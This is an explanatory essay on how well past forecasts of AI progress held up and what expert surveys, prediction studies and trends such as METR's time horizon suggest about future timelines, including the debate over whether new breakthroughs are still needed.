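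The old figure of 6 percent in ten years is now almost certainly too low for theoretical AI problems that have an exact statement. OpenAI's claims already include some from theoretical computer science, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But mathematics suits these systems unusually well, because a model can use a program like Lean to check at once whether it has succeeded. Adamczewski and Bloom add that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and they cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it harder to discover the right statement than to prove it. Much of the work on making AI systems pursue their makers' goals is still at the stage of finding the right statements, where neither the conjecture curve nor the rates of 2026 offer much guidance.

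## Expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

Much of AI research has no exact statement to prove and no list of similar problems to count, so people usually ask researchers when they expect breakthroughs. Researchers have been making such predictions since the 1950s, so many of their forecasts are old enough to check.

### Forecasts that were too early

In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that in "much less than 25 years" it would be technically possible for machines to take over every human function in an organisation. He expected them to match the brain's problem-solving within a decade. According to Communications of the ACM, he also thought they would replace professionals, such as scientists and executives, before labourers. His dates were badly wrong, but he may have been right about which jobs machines would take over first. By 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at Anthropic,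 while a 2023 survey of AI researchers still listed folding laundry as a future task.

Simon and Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, 39 years after the prediction.

In July 1966 Seymour Papert asked a group of students at MIT to build a significant part of a visual system over the summer. They would first separate objects from their background, and later name them by comparing them with a list of known objects. He chose the task partly because people could work on its parts independently. Computers could not reliably name objects in ordinary photographs until AlexNet, 46 years later. AlexNet had no such separate parts, because it learned the whole task from labelled examples. The plan to divide the work, which made the project look short, was therefore part of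 the mistake.

Famous failures are a biased sample, though, because people quote bold claims long after they have forgotten cautious ones. Donald Michie's survey in the 1970s covered about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980, and most respondents correctly expected that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an analysis of a larger collection of predictions, reports that people who announce a date in public tend to give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. The field's reputation for overconfidence may therefore come partly from the few researchers who made public predictions.

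### Forecasts that were too late

A player of the board game Go has about 250 possible moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess. Looking four moves ahead means examining about 1.5 million sequences in chess and almost 4 billion in Go. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed in an interview with Wired that it would take ten more years. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

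Coulom knew Go programs as well as anyone, but part of what they lacked came from another field, image recognition. AlphaGo used convolutional networks, which treated the board much like a picture, to discard most of the possible moves before it searched. AlexNet, a convolutional network for recognizing images, was already two years old when Coulom made his cautious guess.

More recent forecasting errors have been about how AI systems would perform on tests. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch introduced it in 2024, Terence Tao expected the hardest problems to resist AI for several years at least. In July 2025 Epoch added 50 harder problems, called Tier 4, and the best model solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent.

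The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in many FrontierMath problems and replaced Tier 4 with a corrected set of 43 problems. But the errors can't explain the rise. Epoch's corrections affected 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Even if that share of the old Tier 4 had been impossible to answer, the score of 5 percent on the full set would equal only about 9 percent on the remaining problems.

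The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts and others about AI. The panel's median forecast was that AI would score 14 percent in 2026 on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of competitive programming tasks. GPT-5.2, already in use at the start of that year, had scored 33 percent, though on an earlier set of problems.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025, a quarter of the same panel's experts gave AI at least an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it no more than 30 percent. Spread evenly over 15 years, these chances come to about 10 and 2 percent a year. Levent Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, in November 2026. If the proof counts, even the optimists would have thought such an early date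 unlikely, unless they expected the chance to be highest at the start.

All these late forecasts concern games with a clear winner or tasks with answers that a program can check, whereas Simon and Papert were forecasting much broader abilities. The record therefore doesn't show that forecasters went from being optimistic to being pessimistic. Forecasters can also describe correctly what will happen but misjudge how likely it is. In 1984, Drew McDermott described an AI winter that he did not expect, and it then happened.

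### A study of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 statements about the future of AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these predictions to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. He and Sotala then compared the 62 predictions by experts with the 33 by journalists, writers and other amateurs.

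The experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) and 13 of the 33 amateurs predicted human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the date of their prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A forecast 20 years ahead is convenient for the forecaster because it makes the subject seem important now but can't be proved wrong for most of a career.

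The evidence is also against the popular "Maes-Garreau law", which says that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts also found almost no correlation between people's age and how long they expected to wait for AI.

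This doesn't prove the later predictions wrong, since their dates had not yet come. But Armstrong and Sotala argue that experts had no way to become good at making them. People develop sound judgement when they repeat similar decisions and quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive does so once or twice, about a machine nobody has built, and may never learn whether the prediction was right.

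They recommended dividing the question into parts and building explicit models that others could criticise. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh followed up with a study of five famous predictions, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), and concluded that models generally do better than expert judgement. But the dates given by models built since then vary even more than the experts' dates. In a 2023 comparison, a model based on the computing power of the brain gave a median date of 2052, one based on statistical priors gave a date after 2100, and one based on how often insights occur gave a date after the year 3000. Each model depends on a disputed assumption about what limits progress, though the assumption is at least visible.

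### What surveys of researchers show

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Its main question asks when there will be *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another version asks when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, thought each had a 50 percent chance of happening.

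| Date of survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The first three rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026.

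The forecast date for AI to be able to do every task hardly changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the next fourteen months. ChatGPT was released during those months. It was a more usable version of a type of model that had existed for two years, so researchers had less reason than the public to be surprised. They seem to have revised their forecasts when they saw what a product could do, rather than when the methods behind it appeared. For the later survey, Grace and colleagues recruited from six conferences and journals instead of two, but respondents from the new ones gave similar answers to the others.

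The two columns are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every or nearly every occupation. Yet respondents put the date for occupations 69 years after the date for tasks in 2023, and 56 years after it in the latest survey. Before answering the occupation question, people had to think about truck drivers, surgeons and the last job that machines would take over, which may have reminded them of difficulties that the task question let them ignore. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason for the gap.

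Even small changes in a question's wording affect the forecasts. In 2023, half the respondents were asked for the year by which a given probability would be reached, and they put the 50 percent date 17 years away, while the other half were asked for the probability by a given year and put it 34 years away. Forecasts for individual tasks also don't fit the overall trend. Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast date for AI doing everything moved 14 years closer, but the dates for 15 of the 18 individual tasks in both surveys moved further away.

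The survey probably also misses some of the best-informed people. Only about 10 percent of those invited to the latest one replied, and frontier AI companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its invitees. Their staff may hold different views. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than people at the large AI companies. Company staff see unreleased models before anyone else, but they also have money and reputation at stake.

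These surveys are therefore better evidence of how opinion has changed than of when anything will happen. A change of 13 years between two surveys with the same questions is informative, but the year 2042 depends heavily on the question AI Impacts chose to ask.

### What researchers think drives progress

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also asked researchers how much less AI would have progressed in recent years if one input had been smaller.

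| Imagined change | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|
| The cost of computing falls 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Half as much work on training data | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as many researchers, of the same quality | 25% |

The losses add up to far more than 100 percent, so they are not shares of the credit. Data is of little use without the compute to train on it, and losing either could reduce the benefit of the other.

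Researchers thought their own numbers mattered least. If half as many people would have made 75 percent of the progress, then the exponent λ in the idea production function is

λ = log 0.75 / log 0.5 ≈ 0.4

provided that problems don't get harder as the field advances. That is close to the 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues measured for the chess program Stockfish. If problems do get harder, the same answer implies a larger λ, because a smaller field would have had easier problems left to work on.

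For the question about algorithms, respondents imagined conceptual insights coming half as often. They thought this would reduce progress by twice as much as losing half the researchers. The two answers are consistent only if half the researchers would still have had well over half the ideas, perhaps because many researchers were pursuing the same ones, or because ideas depend more on compute and data than on the number of researchers.

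The figures for money and hardware are harder to reconcile. With the slower fall in hardware prices, a fixed budget would have bought about half as much compute on average, and a quarter as much by the end. Half the funding would also have bought half the compute, as well as fewer people, yet respondents expected it to slow progress much less. Some may have assumed that researchers would waste less money if they had a smaller budget. The answers are opinions about hypothetical pasts and can't be tested, and AI Impacts collected them before ChatGPT was released. They are consistent with Ho and colleagues' finding that growing compute contributed more to language models than better methods did.

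### Why a total is easier to forecast than a single advance

Armstrong and Sotala divide progress into *grind* and *insight*. Grind is work that mostly needs time and money, so people can roughly predict when it will be done. Even video games, which need a lot of creative design, rarely miss their announced release dates by an absurd margin. Insight is an unexpected idea, and people can seldom estimate when one will come.

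Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis. They wrote in 2012 that its age suggested a solution was probably not close, and that anyone who gave a date should allow for a very large error. If Alpöge's proof stands, the problem was solved 14 years later. Based on the earlier record of mathematical conjectures, the chance of a solution within 14 years was about 8 percent, so their judgement was reasonable even if the solution came sooner than they expected.

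Forecasting a total is easier because some of the errors cancel. Suppose a test has 100 problems, and AI typically first solves each one about five years earlier or later than forecast. A forecast of when AI will have solved half the problems will typically be off by only seven or eight months.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives some support to this. The project asked people in advance how AI would do in 2025 on a list of measures. The median answer was about right on test scores and too low on AI companies' revenue. The respondents were volunteers, many of whom expected fast progress, so the result shows only that one such group did well in one year.

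Errors cancel only if they are independent, and one new model can affect the results on every problem in a test at once. This happened with FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems were all extremely hard. Scores stayed near zero while models were too weak, then approached 100 percent soon after models were strong enough. Forecasting scores on such a test is almost like forecasting a single named advance. Scores on a test with easy, medium and very hard tasks should rise more evenly, because each new model can solve somewhat harder tasks than the last.

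METR's *time horizon* is a measure of that broader type. It is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs for the task. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated that it had recently been doubling about every four months.

Experts have not simply extended this line. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel forecast the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest such task took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, and 8 hours in 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes only one and a quarter doublings, so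 the experts were in effect predicting that each doubling would soon take more than two years.

If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach 8 hours in about September 2027, and if it doubled every four, in about February 2027. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests, predicted 2028, and the public predicted 2037. The experts may know of an obstacle, such as a shortage of chips or data, that justifies expecting a slowdown. But their forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was too low, and Coulom's date for Go was about eight years too late, so experts' doubts about a steady trend deserve less weight than their knowledge might suggest.

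### Are new ideas still needed?

The main disagreement about AI's future is whether progress now depends on steady work or new insight. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52 percent thought artificial general intelligence would take a fundamental breakthrough. Another 19 percent thought present methods were enough, and 26 percent thought they might be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 70 percent thought a breakthrough was necessary for AI far beyond the best human experts. With so few respondents, each figure could easily be off by ten points.

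Two of the people who made neural networks succeed agree with the majority. One of them, Yann LeCun, called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in September 2026. He argues that they learn from text, which contains little about how the physical world behaves, and so cannot predict the results of actions well enough to plan. He calculates that a four-year-old child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about 2 million bytes a second through the eyes. That makes roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. The child understands falling objects and closed doors, which the model can learn about only from descriptions.

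LeCun's record on this point is mixed. In January 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that pushing a table also moves an object on it. Language models could answer questions about such situations within about a year. They had evidently learned more about the world from text than he thought possible, though answering these questions is easier than acting in the physical world.

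Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet, bases his doubts on how much practice models need. He told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that they generalise much worse than people do. A model can score very highly on programming tests but still introduce a second error when asked to fix the first, and then bring back the first. He compared such a model to a student who has practised competition problems for 10,000 hours and is worse at other work than one who practised for 100 hours and has a feel for the subject. He thinks the years from 2020 to 2025 were an age of scaling, when companies could improve models by making them larger, and that the field now has to return to research. Both men run companies founded on approaches they consider better, so they gain if investors agree with them.

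A panel of experts writes a report for the AI100 study every five years. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, summarises the panel's conclusion that larger models are running into limits of data and compute, so developers are turning to models that do more calculation when they answer a question. The panel also notes that few people foresaw the present state of AI even five years ago.

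People who expect faster progress point to the trends. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that if the length of tasks AI systems can do keeps growing as it has, then in 2027 they could do tasks that take a person weeks. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The median forecast in the AI Futures Project's survey was 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task.

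Other forecasters extrapolate AI companies' revenue, which has the advantage of reflecting what customers find useful enough to pay for, rather than test scores. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. At that pace, it would reach $20 trillion, about two-thirds of the present American economy, in 2031, only six years after 2025. By then, either AI will be doing a large part of all paid work or growth will have slowed, but the calculation can't show which.

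The two sides disagree more about methods than about dates. Sutskever expects a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between about 2030 and 2045. LeCun wrote in 2024 that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade. Both ranges start close to the AI Futures Project's median. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, most of whom are less well known, are much more cautious. Their median date for AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation is 2050, even assuming it arrives before 2100.

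The Cybernews poll shows the same thing. Two-thirds of respondents said that artificial general intelligence already existed or would arrive within five years, and just over half said it needed a breakthrough. At least 18 percent must therefore have given both answers, so some researchers evidently do not expect a long wait just because an idea is missing.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each side is forecasting. The trend in task length already includes the effects of earlier ideas, such as training models to reason in steps before they answer, so people who extend it need only assume that useful ideas will keep coming about as often as before. LeCun and Sutskever believe that one particular ability is missing. If they are right, the trend could continue for years on tasks that don't need that ability and then slow on those that do.

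The measurements can't yet settle Sutskever's claim. METR considers its time horizons unreliable above 16 hours because it currently has too few long tasks, and its tasks are mostly software problems with a clear measure of success. A better test would be whether a model can take up an unfamiliar job and improve at it over several weeks from the few corrections a colleague would give, which he says people can do and models can't.
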